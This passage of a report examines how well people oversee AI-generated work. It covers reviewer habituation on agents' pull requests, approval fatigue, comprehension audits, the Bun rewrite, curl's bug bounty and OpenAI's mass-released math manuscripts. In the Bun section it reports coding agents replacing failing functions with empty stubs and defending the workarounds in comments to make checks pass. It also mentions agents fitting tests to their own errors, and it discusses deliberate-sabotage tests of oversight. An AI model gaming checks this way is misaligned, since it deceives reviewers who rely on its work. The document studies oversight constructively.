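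A project may review more of its agents' work while each reviewer reads it less closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the AIDev dataset. For each of the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times between January and July 2025, they compared earlier reviews with later ones. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

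When the reviews were divided into tenths by the reviewers' experience, requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth to 5.6% in the last, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong stop looking carefully. They have some evidence against other explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient about all code. In the same repositories, approvals of human-written work fell from 38% of reviews in January to 29% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose from 31% in January to 42% in July.

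Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the agents' code got better. The main agents all received updates in 2025. They argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

This argument is weak. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and approvals generally need fewer comments than requests for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose anyway. Spending less time on code with fewer faults is also reasonable if a review should take less effort than the harm it prevents would justify. And experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, as the .NET team did. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many approved changes, early and late, turned out to be faulty, and Yu and colleagues didn't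 have that data.

Their figures give some sign that reviewers were overloaded. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of the increase is probably waiting time, since reviewers are unlikely to have spent ten more hours reading.

Users of coding tools also give another kind of approval, often many times a day, when an agent requests permission to run a command or edit a file. According to tianpan.co (2026), Anthropic has reported that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. The company also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A team at Google Cloud similarly reports that its own developers began clicking "Approve" by reflex when faced with a constant stream of tiny decisions.

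The 93% approval rate by itself is poor evidence that users are careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99%, almost the same as a user who approves everything without looking. To distinguish careful users from careless ones, Anthropic would need to measure what share of the harmful requests users approve. The Google Cloud account is better evidence that people stop reading, but it comes from one team and has no figures.

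Anthropic has since reduced its reliance on these approvals. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* is one account of the change.

This 2026 article reports that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would by default use a separate program, a classifier, to check whether the agent's actions are destructive, irreversible or unauthorised. This is safer only if the classifier misses fewer harmful actions than a tired user does.

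### How much reviewers write

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) measured effort by discussion length. They collected 278,790 conversations, each attached to a block of changed lines, from 300 projects. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed agent-written code than when they reviewed human-written code, with roughly 1.97 comments compared with 1.76.

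The comment count includes the agents' own replies, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean closer human scrutiny. Agents replied in about two-thirds of the conversations, so people wrote at most about 1.3 of the average 1.97 comments. Some of the extra discussion was also wasted. In one project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then said it could not create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns.

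The agents' replies distort another result. Zhong and colleagues report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change without any exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. But most conversations about agent-written code included such an exchange. Among conversations without one, about half led to a change, whoever had written the code.

Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. Suggestions with neither a question nor a criticism made up 12% and 33%, respectively, which fits the many commands that Duma and colleagues found. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, but asking is also one way they come to understand a change. The evidence is thinner than the total number of conversations suggests, because people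 reviewed identifiable agent work in only 6,519 of them.

Bodkin and colleagues measured the number of comments against the amount of code in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. They separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, and called them "fleet operators" on the assumption that they use automation to submit work in bulk. Some may run many agents at once, but the researchers classified them by volume alone and did not check how much of their work AI had written.

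The figures for June 2026 were:

| | Detected AI use | No detected AI use | Fleet operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person, counting every pull request equally | 71% | 79% | 20% |
| Reviewed by another person, weighting repositories by their regular contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Comments per thousand lines, on reviewed pull requests | 1.44 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

The choice of weights removes the gap between the first two columns. For example, suppose one repository has a single developer, who merges 900 pull requests and gets 10% of them reviewed. Another has nine developers, who merge 100 and get 90% reviewed. The review rate is 18% if every pull request counts equally, but 82% if each repository is weighted by its number of developers. The 82% rate describes the project where a typical developer works. The 18% rate describes the typical pull request, which makes it more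 useful for judging how much unreviewed code is merged.

The low rate for fleet operators is down from about 50% in early 2024, but most of the fall comes from repositories that were new or less active. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, the rate was still 44% in June 2026.

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 for pull requests without detected AI use. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, but pull requests also got longer. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed pull request in this group grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Pull requests with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each, so their lower rate per line comes entirely from their greater length.

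The line counts include files generated by tools, which few people would read. Still, if reviewers spend similar effort on long and short pull requests, they must be reading the long ones faster. The inspection teams at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages in a meeting.

### Why the studies disagree

People reviewed between 16% and 88% of agents' pull requests, depending on the study. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

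| Study | Pull requests included | What counts as a human review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not | Any comment by a person, but not a silent approval | 16% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | Any human review, including by the developer who started the agent | Under 50% in mid-2025, about 88% in February 2026 |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged within eight weeks, AI repositories only | A formal review by a person other than the author | 71% in June 2026 |

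Leaving out unmerged pull requests raises the share that people have reviewed, because projects abandon many that no person has looked at. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people.

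The rule about authors can also lead Bodkin and colleagues to count the same behaviour differently. They count an independent review when a developer reviews a pull request that Copilot opened from its own account, because the reviewer and the author are different accounts. They count none when the developer reviews the work of an agent that uses her account.

The disagreement between Agarwal and Yu is smaller than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues say their trend runs opposite to the habituation Yu and colleagues report, but Yu's data end in July 2025, when the improvement in Agarwal's data had barely begun. The two groups also measured different things, so both trends can occur together. Teams can start reviewing work they used to merge unread while individual reviewers become quicker to approve it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the records show what is changing but not why, so they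 built a theory from what practitioners write about review.

Even a consistent definition would not solve the main problem, that the record does not show how carefully anyone checked the code. GitHub stores the same entry for a reviewer who runs the program and reads for 40 minutes before approving as for one who approves after five seconds. The number of comments does not show care either, since a reviewer can leave ten about variable names and miss the bug. And if a developer carefully checks an agent's work on her own machine before she opens the pull request, GitHub has no record of that check.

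Companies could collect better evidence than outsiders can. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using logs of agent sessions to see how long people inspect the output and whether they question it. They also discuss two proposals by Chan and colleagues: a company could trace serious defects back to the reviews that missed them, or it could direct an AI to sabotage some work and see whether its oversight systems catch it. If human reviewers were included, the sabotage test would come closest to measuring a false acceptance rate under working conditions.

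### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues also propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and have the people responsible explain it. The audits are meant for leading AI companies, where staff use AI to build the next generation of AI, and would test whether the people who approve that work understand it.

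The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its plans, code and experiments. They would study the chosen work without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For every important part of the work, at least one of them would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its decisions. They would also need to be familiar with the results, but nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

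A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. This is a stricter form of Boehm's rule that a project should not proceed on an argument that fails. Here, though, the auditors examine what people know rather than whether the design is feasible. The company may not discipline individuals over the result.

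In one of the paper's invented examples, agents have written about 70% of a program that tries different ways of training a model and automatically promotes the best result. People reviewed every pull request, and all the automatic checks passed. The team leader tells the auditors that the program excludes runs that stop early. When they ask to see where, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

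In a second example, an engineer cannot explain a strange result and gives a poor reason for setting it aside. The team passes because the engineer knows what was done and recognises the gap when questioned. The audit tests understanding, so a team can pass even if its research is bad.

Auditors would check only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume they recognise every failure. If they missed half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Sampling is better at revealing a general decline than at catching a particular failure.

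Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If this effect carries over to code review, the prospect of an audit could improve even reviews that are never audited.

No company has tried it, however, and it would be difficult in practice. The auditors need to be as expert as the people they question, and few people are. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. There are also only a few leading AI companies, so auditors who depend on them for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Competition gives the companies themselves a reason to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like regulators to require the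 audits, partly to remove these pressures.

Teams might also learn the material just before the meeting. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder, but the auditors still have to judge what people understood when they approved the work, possibly months earlier. People who understand the work can also miss faults in it.

A first pilot may not settle whether the method works. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their pilot could not show which was true. The auditors could partly resolve this by including a few projects whose developers admit that they have not read the code.

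## What reviewers and scientists report in surveys and in their own writing

Repository records rarely show why a reviewer approved a change. Researchers can learn more by asking reviewers or reading their published accounts of their work. But reviewers may misremember what they do, or describe what they think they should do.

### A theory built from blogs and Reddit

Agarwal and colleagues could not explain the trends in their repository data, so they studied what programmers write in public about code review. They collected 38,709 documents, about four-fifths of them Reddit threads and the rest blog posts and articles. They filtered out irrelevant documents using keywords and a language model, then drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026.

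Three AI "coders" then labelled the ideas in each document. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways AI harms review, and one looked for ways it helps. Every label had to come with an exact quotation that a person could check. The researchers also tried having a model extract causal claims directly, but many of the 15,029 results were shallow or repetitive, so they built the theory by hand, using a model to search the quotations.

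The theory describes 67 relationships among 26 factors, such as review load, reviewer skill and code quality. In 64 of the relationships, an increase in one factor either raises or lowers another. Practitioners disagree about the direction of the other three.

The researchers were also validating AI-generated work. They audited all 67 relationships, but reading all 109,951 quotations was not feasible. Such an audit can catch a relationship that the quotations do not support, but it would probably miss an idea that all three AI coders overlooked.

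People who publish opinions about coding tools tend to be early adopters with strong views. Companies that sell AI reviewers also write about code review, and one of the three web searches deliberately included their sites. Some authors write just after something has gone wrong, and AI may have written some of the documents. Agarwal and colleagues paired each search query with its opposite to balance the opinions, but a large sample cannot remove a bias that most of its sources share. They describe their theory as proposed, not validated, and it is best read as a list of plausible mechanisms.

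### From too much code to too little understanding

If a team's agents double the number of changes while its reviewers' hours stay the same, reviewers have half as long for each change. Many practitioners say that people in this position start to skim. A reviewer who skims a change does not learn why the code works as it does. Agarwal and colleagues call this missing knowledge "comprehension debt". The reviewer then needs more time to understand the next change to the same code, and if she doesn't have that time, she skims again.

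Giving reviewers more hours would relieve this problem but could erode their skill, because programmers who review more write less code, and practitioners think reviewing skill depends partly on coding skill. Practitioners also complain that reading agents' code for hours is exhausting, which makes careful reading less likely.

The first step, in which a heavy load leads to shallow reading, has the best support, including inspection records from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The later steps are mostly untested. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less about a library when they used AI, but they did not test what people learn from reviewing code.

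A team can lose understanding of its code even if its reviewers are careful. If they focus on a change's purpose and design and leave the individual lines to an AI reviewer, they may approve a sound design without knowing how the code implements it.

AI-written code is also often tidy, and reviewers may take this as a sign of competence, read less closely and miss more faults. A reviewer who has seen an agent answer the same request in different ways tends to be more sceptical and read its work more closely, which takes longer. This fits the earlier experiments, in which Wen's judges accepted more wrong answers once the answers had become more convincing, and Beck's sceptical participants were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values.

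### Where practitioners disagree

Two of the three contested relationships are the effects of fully automated review on code quality and on security. Supporters say AI reviewers find real defects, including security holes that span several files. According to one article, CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, caught about 82% of planted bugs, with 15% false positives. Critics say such tools catch style problems, miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and flag safe code. In the test by Shen, Zhang and Wang, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 55% of the wrong patches at its best setting. But those patches had already passed a benchmark's tests, so their faults were probably harder to find than planted bugs.

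How many faults a team catches with an AI reviewer depends largely on whether people keep reviewing. Suppose a person catches 60% of faults, an AI reviewer catches 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch 80%, but if the AI replaces the person, the team catches only 50%. If the person relaxes because the AI has already looked, the pair still catches more than she used to catch alone as long as her own rate stays above 20%. That threshold is higher if she and the AI tend to miss the same faults.

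The third disagreement is about whether review rules delay changes. Practitioners who disagree may have different rules in mind, since requiring a person to approve every change lengthens the queue, while requiring approval only for risky changes can shorten it. In the earlier example of a reviewer who receives 50 changes a week, the average wait was 11.25 working hours. Exempting ten of those changes would cut the wait to 2.25 hours, though it would fall by less if the exempt changes were the quick ones to review.

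### How reviewers decide what to read

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how 239 code reviewers in 31 countries decide which AI-written pull requests are worth their time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by the same team, covers what makes reviewers trust and approve such pull requests. Both papers give the same figures for the sample, so they evidently describe one survey, and neither independently confirms the other.

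The team found email addresses for 3,873 developers on GitHub projects and also advertised on LinkedIn. It received 261 responses, so at most about 7% of those developers replied. Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. They know the work well, but people with strong opinions about it were probably more likely to answer.

Before reviewing an AI-written change in detail, 67% of respondents want it to pass its automated tests, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change. The most common reason for putting off a review is a vague, generic description that appears to be AI-written (65%), followed by missing tests and very large, undivided changes (51% each).

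The respondents also said how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its tests, without asking for more explanation:

| Kind of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tidying | 86% | 74% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
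| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The kind of change matters more to respondents than who wrote it, and Boehm would have wanted reviewers to divide their effort this way. The gap between human and AI authors is largest for restructuring, where the main claim is that nothing else has changed, and ordinary tests may not show otherwise. These gaps may be too large because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, which could have prompted stricter answers.

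### What evidence they want

Sixty-one per cent of respondents say they require more evidence for AI-written changes, and 11% say they require less. The kind of evidence changes too:

| Reviewers' answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Most often approve once they can reason through the critical cases | 28% | 55% |
| Most often approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
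| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Ask for clarification to check difficult logic | 71% | 50% |
| Block a change if they cannot settle a remaining doubt in time | 19% | 44% |

Reviewers therefore look at the tests more often when AI wrote the change, but fewer treat them as sufficient. This is reasonable if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because the tests may repeat its mistake, as they did in the .NET regular-expression case.

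The respondents selected about three kinds of checks on average, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. When they ranked their activities by time spent, running the code ranked higher for AI-written code than for human-written code, and writing feedback ranked lower. If they work this way in practice, they may check the current change adequately but teach their colleagues less.

For AI-written changes, 36% of respondents want a summary of which parts AI wrote, and 34% want a statement from the submitter such as "I can explain and maintain this change". For human-written changes, the figures are 12% and 16%. But an agent can write such a statement as easily as the code. When judging AI-written changes from newcomers, 82% of respondents give a lot of weight to a professional response to the reviewer's first comments, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Answers to a reviewer's questions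 are harder to fake than a profile, though an agent could draft them too.

### Who should bear the cost

In answers to open questions, many respondents said that the submitter should do more of the checking before asking for a review. One objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers could classify 128 people's answers about differences in effort. Of these people, 43% described strain or frustration at doing checks that the submitter had skipped, and 17% said they cared about the quality of the work and not how someone had produced it. Some people said both.

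Rahman and colleagues call this leftover work "reviewability debt". Lijo (2026) similarly argues in *Counting the Bandages* that some of the time AI appears to save in productivity figures has only moved, for instance from the person who wrote something to the person who finds the mistake in it. In the respondent's example, the submitter could truthfully report saving ten minutes even though the project had lost 50.

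Survey respondents were asked to propose one new team rule. Of the 171 usable answers, a third proposed requiring evidence suited to the change. For a database change, the submitter might supply the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table and a way to undo the change. About one in six answers proposed controlling the volume, for example by limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open. Such a limit would protect reviewers' time, but it would also hold back a contributor who had carefully checked every pull request.

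### What scientists report

Scientists face a similar problem when AI gives them more results and ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so it overstates the saving for scientists as a whole.

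Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends more than a quarter of them checking gains less than five and a quarter hours, unless the seven hours already allow for checking.

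These figures depend on people's impressions of their own time, and such impressions were badly wrong in METR's first trial. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI, employs most of the researchers who ran the survey.

Hall also reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. AI is a plausible cause, but a loss of staff or funding could have the same effects. A longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily bad if scientists can tell which ones to test first.

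Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how much longer it can take to test hypotheses than to generate them. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he described the problem to an AI agent, Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked explanation was the team's own unpublished answer. Penadés could recognise it at once because his team had already done the work. A laboratory that hadn't done that work would still have had five hypotheses to test.

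### Stated and recorded habits

Survey answers sometimes match review records. Reviewers say they ask for clarification less often when AI wrote the code, and Zhong and colleagues found that a smaller share of opening comments on agents' code were questions aimed at understanding it.

The survey answers and the repository data agree less on how strict reviewers are. Only 20% of respondents said they would probably accept an AI-written restructuring without further explanation, even if it passed its tests. But in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, projects that merged some work without review merged 41% of agents' restructuring changes that way. Half of all agents' merged pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's.

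This does not prove that the respondents exaggerate, because most of them probably work on other projects and the records end in February 2026. The records also omit checks by reviewers who run an agent's code on their own machines and then approve it without comment. But if reviewers gradually become less careful without noticing, as Yu and colleagues suspect, a survey would not reveal it.

Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject suggested code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically clear effect. In the survey, however, 65% of respondents say they start with less trust in AI-written changes. Both results can be right, because a reviewer on a real project also knows who submitted the change and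 whether that person can explain it. But distrust of AI offers little protection if it does not make people reject more bad code.

People may also describe themselves as more welcoming than their projects are. Only 13% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, and 56% said they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Yet closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure in the 281 project policies that Hora and colleagues analysed. Afroz and colleagues estimate that one-time contributors now get about 18% fewer of their pull requests merged than they otherwise would. Individual reviewers may be more lenient than policies written to handle large numbers of submissions, or they may have given the answer that sounded fairer.

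In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They could also have checked answers outside the chat, by running the code, opening the cited paper or asking a colleague. A follow-up isn't always an independent check, because a model asked whether its own answer is right may repeat the mistake.

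## Cases from software, mathematics, medicine and AI laboratories

Surveys and repository records cover thousands of reviewers but include little about how any of them checked a particular piece of work. A case report can describe who did the checking, what they relied on and which faults they missed. It can't provide a general error rate, and the people who write such reports usually have a stake in the outcome.

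### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its team had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and kept having to fix the resulting crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the result after 11 days. This is an insider's account of a success, since Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

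The port added just over a million lines. A four-person Fagan inspection of them would take about 60,000 working hours, or some 32 years of one person's time, by the crude arithmetic used earlier for the .NET team's 95,000 lines. Sumner never planned to read everything and relied mainly on Bun's tests, AI reviewers and selective reading.

The tests made the project possible. They are written in TypeScript and exercise Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. On Linux they make about 1.4 million comparisons. They also existed before the port, which made it harder for the agents to fit them to their own mistakes, as the .NET agent had done with regular expressions. The agents could still have disabled some tests, but Sumner checked by hand that they were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

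At least two copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code that another copy wrote. They saw the change without the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same block of memory twice. It freed the block immediately and also passed it to a library that would free it a moment later.

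Sumner read the translation guide, watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days and compared much of the new code with the old. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When the reviewers or agents went wrong, he generally changed their instructions and left them to repair the code, which Morris's terms would describe as being on the loop. For example, when told to make every component compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

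Much of Sumner's process resembles Boehm's spiral model, although he doesn't mention Boehm. He first set aside a week to find out whether the idea worked, and expected that it wouldn't. The agents translated three files before they attempted all 1,448. He merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he regarded merging as a commitment to the rewrite but left the decision to release it for later. However, he describes pressing the merge button himself, and his account includes no equivalent of Boehm's review by everyone concerned.

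The release came in stages too. Anthropic put the port into its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, when the latest public version of Bun was still the Zig one. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found evidence of this by searching his copy of Claude Code for Bun's version number. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch, which is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but says little about the rest.

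By 8 July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An assertion is a line that checks a condition while the program runs. In Zig, the expression inside an assertion is evaluated in every version of the program, but the kind of assertion the agents chose in Rust is removed from the version that users receive. One of these assertions also registered a file so that a web page could update while its developer was editing it. The feature therefore worked in the team's development version but failed in the users' version. Reading the two languages side by side is a poor way to catch such a fault, because the line looks like a faithful translation.

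Another fault arose when an agent set the block size in a table of file names to 64, where the Zig code used 2,048. The agent added a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real one, but nobody followed this up. The table's capacity fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. This resembles the AI code reviews in which the model described a defect and then accepted the patch, because in both cases no step in the process led to a decision about the warning.

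The nineteen faults are those that somebody noticed and traced within eight weeks of the merge, before the first numbered release. Nineteen would be remarkably few for a million lines, but only if most of the faults had been found by then. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, but the two numbers can't be fairly compared because some of those fixes came from further work on memory leaks after the port.

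After merging, the team set up fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun's parsers huge numbers of strange inputs to find failures. When it finds one, Claude writes a test that reproduces the failure and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. This used reviewers' time very efficiently, because 100 billion runs led to only about 15 pull requests, each with a test that demonstrated the failure.

The case is most relevant to work with a reliable reference. The old Bun defined what the new one should do for almost any input, so nearly all the checking could be verification, and most of the validation had already happened over years of use. A team adding a new feature has no such reference. The supervisor had also written the first version of Bun. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year to do the job by hand is an informed guess. The model's work would have cost about $165,000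 at Anthropic's public prices.

### When maintainers close the door

Sumner chose the task, the agents and the tests, but open-source maintainers often have to review work that strangers generated, with no control over how they generated it.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data. The project had paid people who reported security flaws since 2019. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 and gave his reasons in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The share of reports that described real flaws had once been above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. He attributed the drop largely to reports that people had produced with AI and not checked, and he hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send them.

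A small change in that percentage has a large effect on the reviewers' workload. In an earlier post, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends 20 person-hours for every real flaw when 15% of reports are genuine, and 60 when 5% are. The team cannot safely skip any report, because it might describe a dangerous flaw.

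Stenberg restricted the incentive for reporting flaws but not the use of AI tools. He has praised researchers who used AI to find dozens of real faults in curl and checked the tools' findings before reporting them. That distinction seems right to me insofar as the burden comes from unchecked work, but some careful researchers may look for flaws only when there is a reward. AI may also not be the only cause of the drop in genuine reports, since real flaws should become rarer as a project fixes them.

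### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced the same problem on a larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contained solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

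OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful mode. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Checking takes far longer. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without computer-checkable code, the total would be 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Few people are qualified to read any given manuscript.

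OpenAI had prepared for some of this. In September it began working with an independent advisory group on how to review and communicate such results, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It published the October manuscripts with rules for revising them and kept a public record of changes. The repository included a warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. It also stated that some of those without formal proofs "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in computer science and related fields.

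OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on a construction that no longer worked. Counting the three as separate pieces of evidence that the method was sound would therefore have been the kind of mistake that Bowkis and colleagues fear in safety research.

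By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many manuscripts specialists had read by then. If they had read 100 in total, including these 17, the error rate among those would be 17%.

The release had no intermediate decision points. Under a spiral model, OpenAI might have published 50 manuscripts, found out how quickly specialists could check them and which fields had reviewers to spare, and then chosen the size of the next batch. A faster release does let other mathematicians start building on correct results sooner. But the work of checking falls on people who did not commit to it, a complaint that Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes mathematicians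 as divided between excitement and alarm, partly over how such volumes will affect peer review.

Responsibility for errors is also less settled than in the .NET team, which is accountable for whatever it ships. After an earlier set of results in August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company took responsibility for their correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes this alongside critics who thought OpenAI was falling short of academic norms. Those norms include correcting a paper promptly after publication and having someone understand it beforehand. The second is much harder with hundreds of papers at once.

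### What the proof code settles

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is consistent with Lean catching sign errors, but three papers that share a single error are weak evidence.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that readers of a Lean-checked proof must first confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

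That mistake is harmless because the statement is false, so no proof of it will pass. A statement that is too weak, like the incomplete specification of the sorting program, is more dangerous. OpenAI's collection contains a cruder version of this problem. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw the "Lean" badge beside the title could easily assume that it did.

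This also makes the 42% figure for manuscripts with a complete certificate of correctness, given in Leech and colleagues' summary, look too high. They noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later the blog's author reported that people had still not checked this systematically, but said there was no reason to expect the checks to fail.

For many theorems, an expert in Lean can make this comparison by reading a few lines. For others, the statement depends on many layers of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and is famous for its long human proof. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain definitions that affect the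 theorem's meaning. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, someone could inspect those 5,600 lines in about 37 hours, compared with roughly 1,700 hours for the whole, so the formal proof saves a great deal of reading. But that person has to know the groups in question, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

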